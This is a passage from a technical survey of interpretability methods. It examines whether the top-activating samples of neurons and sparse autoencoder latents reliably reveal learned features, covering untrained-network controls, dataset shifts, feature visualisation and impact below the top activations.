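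Such global directions are hard to recognise from top samples. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a direction that combines ten global concepts in a corpus where each sentence expresses exactly one. The top ten samples might contain one sentence for each concept, in which case an annotator would see no pattern. A direction could therefore have a stable, learned meaning even if its top samples were incoherent. Neuron 221 is the opposite case, because its top samples are coherent but it has no stable label.

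### Pool tables and horses

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used the *Network Dissection* method to label the units of a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes, first with ADE20k, a collection of labelled scenes, and then with Pascal, a collection of labelled objects. Of the 123 units in the second-to-last layer that matched a concept in both datasets, 69 received radically different labels (the paper's main text gives 60). Unit 239 was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

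The contents of the datasets explain some of this. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images, and a method can only assign labels that its dataset contains. A unit's labels in two datasets may also name different objects that share a feature. Unit 384 matched washing machines in one dataset and bicycles in the other, and both have a large circle in them, although nobody tested whether that explains the matches.

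Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the relabelled units respond to both concepts. The overlap score for the other dataset's label reached the usual threshold of 0.04 for only seven of the 69 units, so they infer that most of the changes do not come from units with several meanings. That check is biased against rare concepts. A unit's active region covers about 0.5% of positions, so a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels cannot reach 0.04, even if the unit is active on every example. Unit 239 might respond strongly to every horse in ADE20k and still fail the test because the dataset contains too few horses.

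Images also give some evidence on whether top samples form a single neighbourhood. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) measured the distances in activation space among the 100 images that most activated a neuron. The researchers sorted 52 of these images into clusters and discarded the other 48. The images in each cluster aligned much more closely with that cluster's own vector than with the neuron's direction. The top samples therefore included close groups, but much of the top 100 lay outside them.

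*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) divides a language-model unit's high-activation texts into several neighbourhoods. It embeds the texts, sorts them into a fixed number of clusters and labels each cluster separately. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, so the clusters alone do not show that the unit has several meanings.

### Sparse autoencoder latents on new text

Later studies have varied the data for sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents in several ways, but none repeats the blind annotation or the locality score. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) kept the meaning of the texts fixed and changed their form. This controls what changes between the texts much better than swapping whole corpora does. When Bolukbasi and colleagues moved from Quora to Wikipedia, topic, style and sentence form all changed together.

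Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, and recorded which latents were active at the last token of each text in Gemma-3-27B. The overlap between two texts was the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on either. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated English and Russian sentences. The paraphrases have different words and letters from the originals, so the two are not near neighbours as strings of characters. They may well be neighbours inside the network, but training must have brought them together.

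The second part of the study tests labels that language models wrote after reading each latent's top samples. Karne selected latents whose labels described content and that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then checked whether they were also active on other versions of the sentence. In layer 53, these latents were inactive on 7.3% of English paraphrases, 15.4% of the original Russian sentences, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% in Cyrillic.

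Karne points out that choosing latents that already worked in English and Russian exaggerates the gap with Serbian. This choice does not favour either Serbian alphabet, so the difference between 25.6% and 34.6% must come from the script. Karne suggests that the latents work best on the forms most common in training, and Serbian accounts for less than 0.3% of web pages in a large crawl. A smooth function would also show a gradual decline away from familiar forms, as inputs move away from its peak. Even so, about two-thirds of the Cyrillic sentences still activated the latents, and a manual check found the labels largely accurate for the top samples. These latents seem to track meaning, but over a narrower range than their labels imply.

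Other results are mixed:

- *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) took labels based on chat conversations and tested them on the Pile, biology abstracts and replies from GPT-5. For an SAE trained on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were distributed similarly across the three, which the researchers describe as "fairly robust". They sampled only latents active in more than 10% of documents, which probably favours general properties over narrow topics.
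- In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), one Llama latent associated with unsupported statements had similar top samples in a second corpus of chat conversations. The researchers had singled this latent out, so it shows that a pattern can survive a swap and not how often one does.
- Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, searched one dataset for Gemma 2 latents that separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The best reached about 80% accuracy there but transferred inconsistently to other datasets. Some of those datasets had good latents of their own, which the search on the first dataset had missed.
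- *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a latent that is most active on the English phrase "living room" and inactive on French text.

Top examples from a corpus can also miss a property that a latent responds to. *From Input to Output* (2026) examines a latent with 45 stored top examples on Neuronpedia, an online directory of latents. Most of them centre on the word "the". The researchers then fed the model its vocabulary one token at a time and found 22 tokens that activated the latent, none of which occurred in the 45 examples. The strongest were "InThe" and "inthe", followed by "Nei", "Nella" and "Nel", which are Italian for "in the". In a follow-up with six short templates, one such token ranked first in five and second in the other. The latent appears to respond to an English article if judged by the stored examples alone, but the single-token results suggest that it responds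 to the phrase "in the" in at least two languages.

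## Do untrained networks give equally interpretable top samples?

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents get about the same automated interpretability scores in language models with random weights as in trained ones. But in a network for images and sounds, training greatly changed the top samples of single units. These results are compatible because the SAE latents of language models with random weights respond mostly to single tokens, which even an untrained network can distinguish.

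### What random weights leave in place

The untrained-network control keeps the architecture and data but replaces the trained weights with random ones. Interpretability researchers borrowed it from tests of saliency maps. Testing random directions in a trained network does not fully remove the influence of training, because training shaped the representation that contains those directions. Random weights remove this influence too, so any coherence among the top samples cannot come from training.

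If top samples are equally coherent with and without training, their coherence is not evidence that the network learned anything. The network may still have learned something, since its top samples could resemble each other for a different reason after training than before.

Some coherence should survive because random layers roughly preserve which inputs are near each other. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W* with *m* rows, whose entries are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 1/*m*. Averaged over the possible matrices,

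$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx - Wy\|^2 = \|x - y\|^2$$

For a single matrix, the squared distance typically differs from this average by a fraction √(2/*m*), or about 2% when *m* is 4,096. Adding a ReLU changes distances more. In a very wide random layer, two inputs of equal length at an angle θ come out at an angle θ′, where

$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

One layer maps inputs 10 degrees apart to outputs 9.8 degrees apart, and inputs 90 degrees apart to outputs about 71 degrees apart. Nearby inputs stay closer together than distant ones, but the difference shrinks with each layer.

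The architecture also adds structure. Even a random convolutional filter responds equally to the same patch in any position. A transformer gives every occurrence of a token the same starting vector, its embedding, and each layer adds its output to form a running total called the residual stream. With random weights, occurrences of the same token are likely to remain close together in the residual stream. This holds even if the embeddings are random too, and different tokens still start in different directions because two random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

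### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to SAEs. They used five language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model;
- a model with random numbers in place of all weights, drawn with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix;
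- a model randomised in the same way, except that it kept the trained embeddings;
- the model's actual starting weights, before any training ("step 0");
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but replaced the embedding with a new random vector every time a token occurred.

For each version, they trained SAEs on the residual stream at several layers, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. The SAEs learned from data even when the language model had not, so coherent latents in a random model could reflect what the SAE learned about the text.

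Like Korznikov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues judged latents with automated interpretability scoring, which tests a written explanation by using it to predict a latent's activations. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), two systems dominate. In OpenAI's system, GPT-4 simulates the activations from the explanation. EleutherAI's Delphi system replaced the simulation with simpler classification tasks and cut the cost by a factor of about 150.

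Heap and colleagues scored explanations of latents with a classification task called fuzzing. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation from the passages that activated a latent most. The same model then used the explanation to predict whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activated the latent. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect classification gives 1. They also used detection, in which the model predicts whether a passage activates the latent at all.

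They scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. The results for the trained and random models were much closer to each other than to the noise control, across model sizes and layers. Training SAEs on a billion tokens for two of the models gave similar results, as did changing the number of latents and how many were active.

Heap and colleagues report overall scores only in graphs, but they also give individual scores for 16 latents from each version of the largest model, two from each of eight layers. The table shows the averages for these latents. It also includes token entropy, which measures how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. An entropy of 0 means all the activation in the top passages falls on a single token.

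| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing score | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

With so few latents, score differences of a few hundredths mean little. The much larger gap between the noise control and the other versions suggests that these latents become interpretable when a token has the same vector each time it appears, whether or not the other weights are trained.

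This is close to what the continuity explanation predicts. In the random models, each token's occurrences form a cluster in the residual stream, and an SAE can fit a latent to such a cluster. The latent's top samples are near neighbours, and they look coherent because they contain the same token. When the noise control separates those occurrences from the start, the top samples no longer look coherent.

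### Single tokens and broader concepts

Latents from trained and random models can differ even when their scores are similar. Heap and colleagues suspected that random models would support only simple latents, and tested this with token entropy. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, meaning that later latents responded to a wider range of tokens, but it stayed low at every depth in the random models.

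The 16 latents per version show the same pattern. From layer 16 onwards, the lowest entropy among the trained model's latents was 0.41, while the highest among the three random versions was 0.16. One latent in a random version activated on "vegetables" and another on the ampersand. Many activated on fragments of words, such as "Sant" in "Santorini" and "Santini". In the trained model, one late latent activated on words in passages about funerals, and another on the surnames of actresses such as Angelina Jolie and Lena Dunham.

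High entropy alone does not show that a latent represents an abstract concept, since the noise control's latents had high entropy but were uninterpretable. The trained model differed in having some latents with both high entropy and high scores. In the random models, scores tended to fall as entropy rose, because an explanation that works for one token is harder to extend to a mixture of unrelated tokens.

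Most latents in random models therefore seem to track one token or a few. Keeping the trained embeddings made little difference in the small sample, although trained embeddings could place related words near each other. The trained model's early latents were also fairly token-specific, so the control gives most reason to doubt coherent top samples as evidence of learned features when they come from early layers or all contain the same token.

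Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why SAEs work on random models. One is that text already has a sparse structure, in which each input combines a few of many possible features, and random layers preserve it. If an input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* contains a few active features and *D* assigns each feature a direction, then

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The layer changes the features' directions but not which features are active. The other possible reason is that random networks make data look sparser than it was. One test of this used artificial data generated from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, along with unstructured normal noise, and passed both through a small random network. The structured data was much easier to represent sparsely than the noise before the network, but afterwards the two were almost equally easy.

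They leave open which effect matters more in language models. Added sparsity alone would probably not produce interpretable latents, because sparse patterns that arise from noise need not correspond to anything in the text.

### Problems with the score

An early version of the study, titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that SAEs offer limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The later version attributes the problem more to the evaluation than to the SAEs. It states that the result is compatible with SAEs finding meaningful features in trained models, but that a high average score is not sufficient evidence that they do.

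One test gives good reason to doubt the interpretability score. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues used SAEs with 1/32 as many latents as usual and only four active at once. The share of the activations' variance that these SAEs explained differed clearly from that of the standard SAEs, yet their interpretability scores were similar. The score might therefore also fail to reflect important differences between trained and random models.

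Some individual scores are also hard to reconcile with the explanations. For one latent in a random model with trained embeddings, the marked text in all five displayed passages is "unted", in words such as "haunted" and "vaunted". The explanation is about the token "ol", yet its fuzzing score is 0.93. A judge that sees several marked passages together could notice the repeated fragment and ignore the explanation, which would favour single-token latents. Alternatively, the explanation may have come from passages other than the five displayed.

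The opposite error occurs in the trained model, where one latent in layer 28 looks more interpretable than its score of only 0.71 suggests. All five passages displayed for it concern the company Procter & Gamble, but the explanation describes short fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, point out that scoring a latent through an explanation mixes the quality of the explanation with the interpretability of the latent. They adapt the tests to work without a written explanation.

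Scores also depend on choices unrelated to the network. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text corpus, the examples drawn from it, the model that writes the explanations, and the wording of the explanations. It concludes that such choices account for most of the variation in scores. A small difference between a trained and a random model is therefore hard to interpret unless the rest of the procedure is identical.

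Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem in a trained language model, where ordinary and partly random SAEs got nearly equal scores. They also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When the features varied widely in frequency, four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. So similar explained variance in trained and random models would be weak evidence that the SAEs had found equally real features.

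### Tests that separate trained from random models

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, includes a direct follow-up to the work of Heap and colleagues. It compares SAEs trained on layer 10 of the fully trained Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on the same layer of the untrained (step-0) model. Automated interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. The paper suggests that its result may differ from the original partly because it used detection instead of fuzzing.

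Their detection test can show only a limited difference between trained and untrained networks. For each latent, the judge sees four passages chosen because they activate it and ten random passages. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time.

Two tests based on labelled concepts separated the models more clearly, with the trained model's SAEs doing significantly better on both. In sparse probing, which Korznikov and colleagues also used, a simple classifier has to recognise a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from very few latents. The other test starts with a classifier that confuses profession with gender because its training examples included only male professors and female nurses. The researchers remove the latents most associated with gender and check whether the classifier becomes better at recognising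 professions.

However, a classifier that read the whole residual stream was 84% accurate on the random model, compared with 94% on the trained one. Much of the information needed to recognise a profession or a programming language is already in the words, and random layers preserve it. Finding that information in a representation is therefore weak evidence of learning. Testing whether a few latents isolate it is more useful.

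The random model scored better on another test, which measures whether removing latents for one concept leaves other concepts intact. *SAEBench* warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the test measures changes in accuracy within one model and the random model started from a lower baseline.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested whether latents reappear when an SAE is retrained from a different random start. They counted a latent as reappearing if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a latent in the new SAE. In a middle layer of trained GPT-2, 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. In a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable,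 though the SAEs could still achieve high detection scores.

This result is somewhat surprising if random-model latents are simply token detectors, since the tokens are the same in every run. One possible reason is that each run may group tokens differently, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 latents. Some latents in the examples from Heap and colleagues appear to combine unrelated tokens, such as one whose explanation lists "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog".

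Stability does not prove that a latent reflects training, because a very common token could have a stable latent in any model, trained or not. But in the trained GPT-2, unstable latents tended to respond to surface features of text. Their explanations mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. Stability therefore provides information that a plausible explanation does not.

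Labelled concepts also help distinguish trained SAEs from random baselines on images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared SAEs trained on CLIP, the image-and-caption model, with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Scores meant to measure whether each latent represents a single concept hardly differed, but scores that matched latents to labelled concepts were clearly lower for the baselines. The experiment randomised the SAE but not CLIP, so it tests the measures more than the effect of training a network.

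### An untrained network for images and sounds

Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017), in *Look, Listen and Learn*, ran the untrained-network control directly on top samples, without an SAE or written explanations. They trained a network, without labels for what the videos showed, to decide whether a video frame and a one-second sound clip came from the same moment of the same video. Separate parts of the network processed the image and the sound, each ending in 512 units.

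They then ranked test clips from a dataset with 34 labelled actions, such as bowling, typing and playing the accordion. For each unit, they kept the five images or sounds that activated it most. If at least four of the five had the same action label, they counted that action as having a high-preference unit. They also tried a weaker threshold of three out of five, and repeated both tests on a copy of the network with random weights.

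| Actions with a matching unit, out of 34 | Images, trained | Images, untrained | Sounds, trained | Sounds, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of the top 5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| At least 3 of the top 5 | 23 | 4 | 20 | 3 |

Arandjelović and Zisserman conclude that the network had learned semantic features. They compared it with an untrained network partly because some of the 512 units might match an action by luck. If the actions were equally common and each unit's top five samples were drawn at random, about four of the 34 actions would meet the weaker criterion, and the untrained network did no better than this. On the stricter criterion, chance would produce a match only about 6% of the time, so the untrained network's one match for images and one for sounds may reflect some structure that is present without training.

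Continuity in the untrained network was therefore not enough to make top samples agree on an action. But the test did not measure other kinds of similarity, such as colour or texture, which could make five images look alike to a person even if they showed five different actions.

The untrained network also retained much more information than its top samples suggest. A classifier trained on its sound features correctly identified 62.5% of clips in a test with 50 kinds of sound, compared with 79.3% for the trained network's features and 2% for guessing. The classifier combines thousands of values, whereas a top-five display shows samples for one unit at a time. Training seems to have made a much larger difference to individual units than to the representation as a whole.

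Random weights may have done so much worse here than in language models for several reasons. Text repeats exactly the same tokens, while two photographs of an accordion may have few pixels in common. An explanation of a text latent can also succeed by naming a word fragment, whereas only actions counted in the image and sound test. Finally, Arandjelović and Zisserman ranked samples by the network's own units, while an SAE is trained to find directions that fit the data. An SAE trained on the untrained image network might therefore find latents with coherent top images, though those images would probably share a colour or texture more often than an action.

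## How much does a unit's maximum say about the rest of its responses?

Top samples show a unit only at its most active, whether or not training produced the pattern they share. Knowing where a function is highest generally reveals little about its values elsewhere, and much of a unit's effect on the network's output comes from other inputs. In one image classifier, the 100 photographs that activated a unit most accounted for an average of about 1.5% of this effect.

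### A grey square and television static

In 2017, Ferenc Huszár gave an example, which Leavitt and Morcos retell, of a unit for which the input that activates it most looks nothing like the inputs it usually responds to. Suppose the unit responds to Gaussian noise, images that look like television static because each pixel value is drawn independently from a normal distribution. An optimiser that searches for the input with the highest activation may still end up with a plain grey square.

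The following function shows how this can happen. It scores an image by how probable the image would be as noise (the logarithm of its probability density, leaving out a constant):

$$a(x) = -\frac{\|x - g\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Here *g* is a uniform grey image and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. The score is highest at *x* = *g*, because grey is the most likely value for each individual pixel. But a noise image almost never has every pixel close to grey. With 150,528 values, it nearly always lies between 386σ and 390σ from *g*. Leavitt and Morcos compare such data to a soap bubble, a thin shell with almost nothing inside.

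This function has a single peak and declines smoothly in the same way in every direction, as the continuity explanation assumes. If the dataset consists of noise images, however, the top nine samples all look like static because every image in the dataset does. They are only slightly closer to the peak than the rest, and about 1.4 times as far from one another as from the peak.

Trained networks often have a similar gap between the peak and the data. Geirhos and colleagues found that optimised images usually activate units much more strongly than natural images do, so in an ordinary network the activation from the top-ranked photograph is usually well below the unit's true maximum. The gap was smaller in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, where a photograph activated some units slightly more strongly than the optimised image did.

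### Predicting a function from its extremes

*Feature Visualization* presents optimised images as a way to find out what parts of a network "are looking for". Geirhos and colleagues turn this into a testable claim that someone who understands a unit should be able to predict its activation on a new input. They then ask how accurate such predictions could be if they were based only on the unit's extremes.

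They treat the unit as a function *f* with bounded inputs and outputs, and assume that the visualisation method perfectly identifies the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, as well as the activations themselves, *f*ₘₐₓ and *f*ₘᵢₙ. A decoder is any rule that uses these four items to predict the unit's activation for every possible input. It could be a formula, a program or a person looking at the pictures. Its error is the largest gap between the predicted and actual activation for any input.

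One decoder ignores the pictures and always predicts *m*, the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum. No activation lies outside that range, so the error is never more than half of it:

$$|f(x) - m| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f_{\max} - f_{\min})$$

The main theorem is that for any decoder and any function, there is another function with the same extremes on which the decoder's error is at least half the range. No decoder can therefore guarantee a smaller error than that.

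The proof needs only two simple functions. Suppose the input is a single number, the minimum is 0 at *x* = 0, and the maximum is 1 at *x* = 1. One function stays at 0 until *x* = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1. The other starts rising immediately, reaches 1 at *x* = 0.5 and stays there. A decoder receives the same four items in both cases, so it must make the same prediction *p* at *x* = 0.5. The true values there are 0 and 1, so the errors are *p* and 1 − *p*, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. (The flat stretches leave ties for the extremes, but giving them a very slight slope removes the ties and hardly changes the errors.)

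These functions are so simple that many reasonable assumptions don't rule them out. A ReLU network can compute both exactly. Neither function ever falls as *x* rises, so assuming that activation never decreases doesn't exclude either one. Assuming that the network minimises its average error on some training distribution doesn't help either, because for each function, one can construct a distribution that it fits best. A decoder can't even reliably predict whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, since at *x* = 0.5 one function is at its minimum and the other at its maximum.

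Even a linear unit can be unpredictable if it has more than one input. In a variant of one of Geirhos and colleagues' examples, an image has two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the unit computes

$$f(x) = (1-b)\,x_1 - b\,x_2 + b$$

for some *b* between 0 and 1. Whatever *b* is, the activation is highest, at 1, when the first pixel is white and the second black, and lowest, at 0, when the colours are reversed. If both pixels are white, the activation is 1 − *b*, which could be almost anything in the range. The extremes reveal which pixel raises the activation and which lowers it, but not how much each matters. Limiting the overall length of the input, rather than the range of each pixel, would help here, because the best input would then point along the unit's weights.

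Geirhos and colleagues argue that their results extend to top dataset samples. A ranking gives the activations of the top *k* images, but for every other image in the dataset it gives only an upper limit, the activation of the *k*-th. If activations run from 0 to 1 and the ninth-highest is 0.9, each of the remaining million photographs could have any activation up to 0.9. The safest prediction for them, 0.45, could be wrong by 0.45, which is hardly better than the 0.5 possible without a ranking.

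These worst-case results show that some function would defeat each decoder, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces such functions. The results are therefore consistent with experiments in which people predicted activations better than chance. Someone who has studied many trained units may usually be right about how a unit whose top nine images show dogs responds to other images. But that knowledge comes from other networks, and the nine images alone can't confirm that it applies to this one. Assuming that it does isn't always safe, because people can alter a network so that its visualisations change while its behaviour on natural images stays almost the same.

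### When the peak predicts its surroundings

Limiting how fast the activation can change rules out some functions. The two functions in the proof each cover the whole range of activation in half the distance between the extremes, so their steepest slope is twice the average slope *s*, where

$$s = \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{\|x_{\max} - x_{\min}\|}$$

If the Lipschitz constant *L* is known but at least 2*s*, both functions are still possible and no decoder can guarantee less error than the halfway guess. *L* can't be smaller than *s*, because the function has to get from its minimum to its maximum, so knowing *L* can improve the guarantee only if *L* is between *s* and 2*s*. If *L* equals *s* and the extremes are at opposite ends of a one-dimensional range, the function must be the straight line between them, and a decoder can recover it exactly.

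Real networks are probably far from this condition. In the copy of AlexNet discussed earlier, the steepest local slope was about 200 times the largest slope between random pairs of photographs, far more than a factor of two. The comparison is only suggestive, because those slopes were for a whole layer and a unit's optimised extremes might differ more in activation than two photographs do.

The theorem is about the worst error anywhere, however, and a peak can be informative about inputs near it even if *L* is large. Every input closer to the peak than

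$$r = \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2L}$$

must have an activation closer to the maximum than to the minimum. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with a range of 1 and *L* = 5, *r* was 0.1 and this region covered up to a fifth of all possible inputs. With ten inputs, and distance measured as the largest difference in any one of them, it covers at most about one ten-millionth.

Smoothness is the continuity objection's reason for distrusting top samples, but it also lets us predict a unit's activations near its peak. A smooth function would have similar images around its peak whatever it had learned. So if a smooth unit's best input is a particular photograph of a dog, the unit will also be active on photographs very close to that one, even if training had nothing to do with it. Smoothness doesn't justify extending this prediction to dogs in general.

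If a unit's function is smooth, its top nine images may be near neighbours, which together provide little more evidence than one image. If the function is less smooth, the top images can come from widely separated parts of the input space, and each reveals less about how the unit responds to nearby inputs. But a property shared by nine widely separated images is much better evidence that the unit responds to that property, because nearness can't explain why they share it.

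Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether units that behave more simply near their top samples are easier to interpret. For 84 units of Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet), they took each unit's 20 most activating photographs, optimised them to increase the unit's activation further, and measured how sharply the direction of steepest increase turned from one step to the next. Units with less turning in the first few steps tended to have higher scores in an earlier experiment on how well people could interpret them (correlation −0.36). The correlation weakened over more steps, and a second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, was almost uncorrelated with the scores (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, and since only one of their two measures showed the effect, the true correlation could easily be weaker than −0.36.

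### Do optimised images avoid the density problem?

Dense sampling can't explain what an optimised image looks like, but the constraints that keep such an image from turning into noise are themselves assumptions about what images should look like. In the notation of Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, the optimiser looks for

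$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; a(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where *R*(*x*) is larger for less natural images and λ sets how much this counts. A picture with a natural appearance may therefore owe that appearance to *R* rather than to the unit.

Some methods penalise fine, high-frequency detail, which can also remove real features such as edges. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. Another approach searches only among images that a generative model can produce. The results look realistic, but Fel and colleagues note that the contribution of the network under study then can't be separated from that of the generative model. For example, if the generative model has learned to make dogs, a dog in the image may come partly from that model.

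Fel and colleagues wanted a weaker assumption. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Their method fixes the magnitudes at their average over a set of natural images such as ImageNet, and optimises only the phases:

$$x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi^*}), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

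where *r* holds the average magnitudes, φ\* the optimised phases, and the inverse transform turns them back into an image. They chose this split because people recognise objects mainly from phase. The fixed magnitudes keep the optimiser from filling the image with high-frequency patterns, which older methods do on large recent networks. But they are the same for every unit, including one with random weights, so they can't be evidence about any particular unit.

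Huszár's unit shows how much the choice of constraint can matter. Without one, the optimiser finds the grey square, and a penalty on fine detail also favours it because it has no detail. Fel and colleagues' method can't produce the grey square, because a uniform image has no wave patterns of the required strength. Every image with the fixed magnitudes lies at the same distance from the grey square, so the example function gives them all the same activation. Without the method's random crops and noise, the optimiser would have nothing to improve, and the picture would reflect the starting phases and ImageNet's average magnitudes. None of these pictures looks like the static that the unit usually responds to.

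Researchers' preferences also influence the results. Yosinski and colleagues introduced several new regularisers because earlier versions of the method had produced less recognisable images. Recognisability is a sensible goal for a tool people use, but if researchers adjust the method to achieve it, it is weak evidence that the unit learned something people would recognise. Optimised images of the same unit may also look alike partly because the same constraint shaped them all.

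### Visualisations take a different route through the network

If an optimised image captures what makes a unit respond to photographs, it should produce activations similar to those photographs' in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues tested this for the last layer of Inception-V1, where each unit corresponds to a known class. They made ten visualisations for each of ten randomly chosen classes and compared their earlier-layer activations with those of photographs, using Spearman correlation, which depends only on how the values rank.

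The similarity scores are scaled so that 1 is the average similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average between photographs of different classes. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, visualisations scored close to 0 when compared with photographs of their own class. A visualisation of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. Similarity rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

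One possible reason is that visualisations look unusual. To test this, the researchers recalculated the scale using photographs from two other datasets, including NINCO, which contains only objects from outside the ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same NINCO class were still much more similar to each other than ImageNet photographs were to visualisations, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the result, although visualisations may be far more unusual than NINCO's photographs.

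The low scores in early layers need some caution, because photographs of two cats may share few edges in the same positions, so the difference in similarity that defines the scale could be small there. The researchers left out layers only where that difference was below 0.01. The low scores in middle layers are harder to dismiss, because earlier work described those layers as responding to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should contain the parts of a cat. The check also covered only units in the last layer, so it doesn't show how visualisations of hidden units behave.

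Top-ranked photographs pass this check automatically because they are natural images, which the network processes in the ordinary way. The density objection still applies to ranking. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other methods, such as dataset samples.

### How much happens below the top?

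Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect on a network comes from the images that activate it most. They set each channel of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and loss on each validation image. The impact *I*(*x*) is the average of these two changes, each expressed as a share of the network's total. If the images are ranked by activation, the share of impact that comes from the top fraction β is

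$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } \beta} |I(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all } x} |I(x)|}$$

The table gives the average share across channels, based on 50,000 images.

| Most activating images | Share of all images | Impact, first layer | Impact, last group of layers | Impact, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
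| 5,000 | 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Across all layers, a unit's 100 most activating images have about 7.6 times the average impact per image, but they are so few that nearly all of the unit's impact comes from other images. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that explaining only the highest activations is not enough to understand a unit.

These figures show that the top samples account for little of a unit's impact, but not whether the rest comes from different kinds of images. About 6,000 of the 50,000 images show dogs. A perfect dog detector that mattered equally on every dog image and not at all on others would have only 1.7% of its impact on its top 100 images, close to the measured average, even though "dog" would describe it completely. The measure also adds up absolute values, so many tiny changes in the network's confidence can outweigh a few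 large ones.

Some units respond to something different at lower activations than at their maximum. Oikarinen and Weng divided the activation range of unit 136, in the last group of layers, into eight equal intervals and counted the classes in each. Snow and skiing dominated at high activations, and dog-like animals at lower ones. The nine highest-activating images would show only snow and skiing. Nearness to the highest peak can't predict the response to dogs, but that response is consistent with a function that has a second, lower peak. The top *k* samples would include that peak only if *k* were large enough. Unit 140 was more consistent, responding to birds throughout, though to different kinds at different levels. Oikarinen and Weng chose both units as illustrations, so they don't show how common such changes are.

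### Testing a label across the whole range

To describe lower activations as well, Oikarinen and Weng explain each unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". The predicted activation is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where *P*(*c*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that image *x* contains concept *c*ᵢ. They fitted the weights to all levels of activation and scored the predictions by their correlation with the real activations on images they had held back. In the last group of ResNet-50 layers, the average correlation was 0.38 for their best version, compared with 0.12 for labels from *Network Dissection* and 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, a method that matches units to words using their top images.

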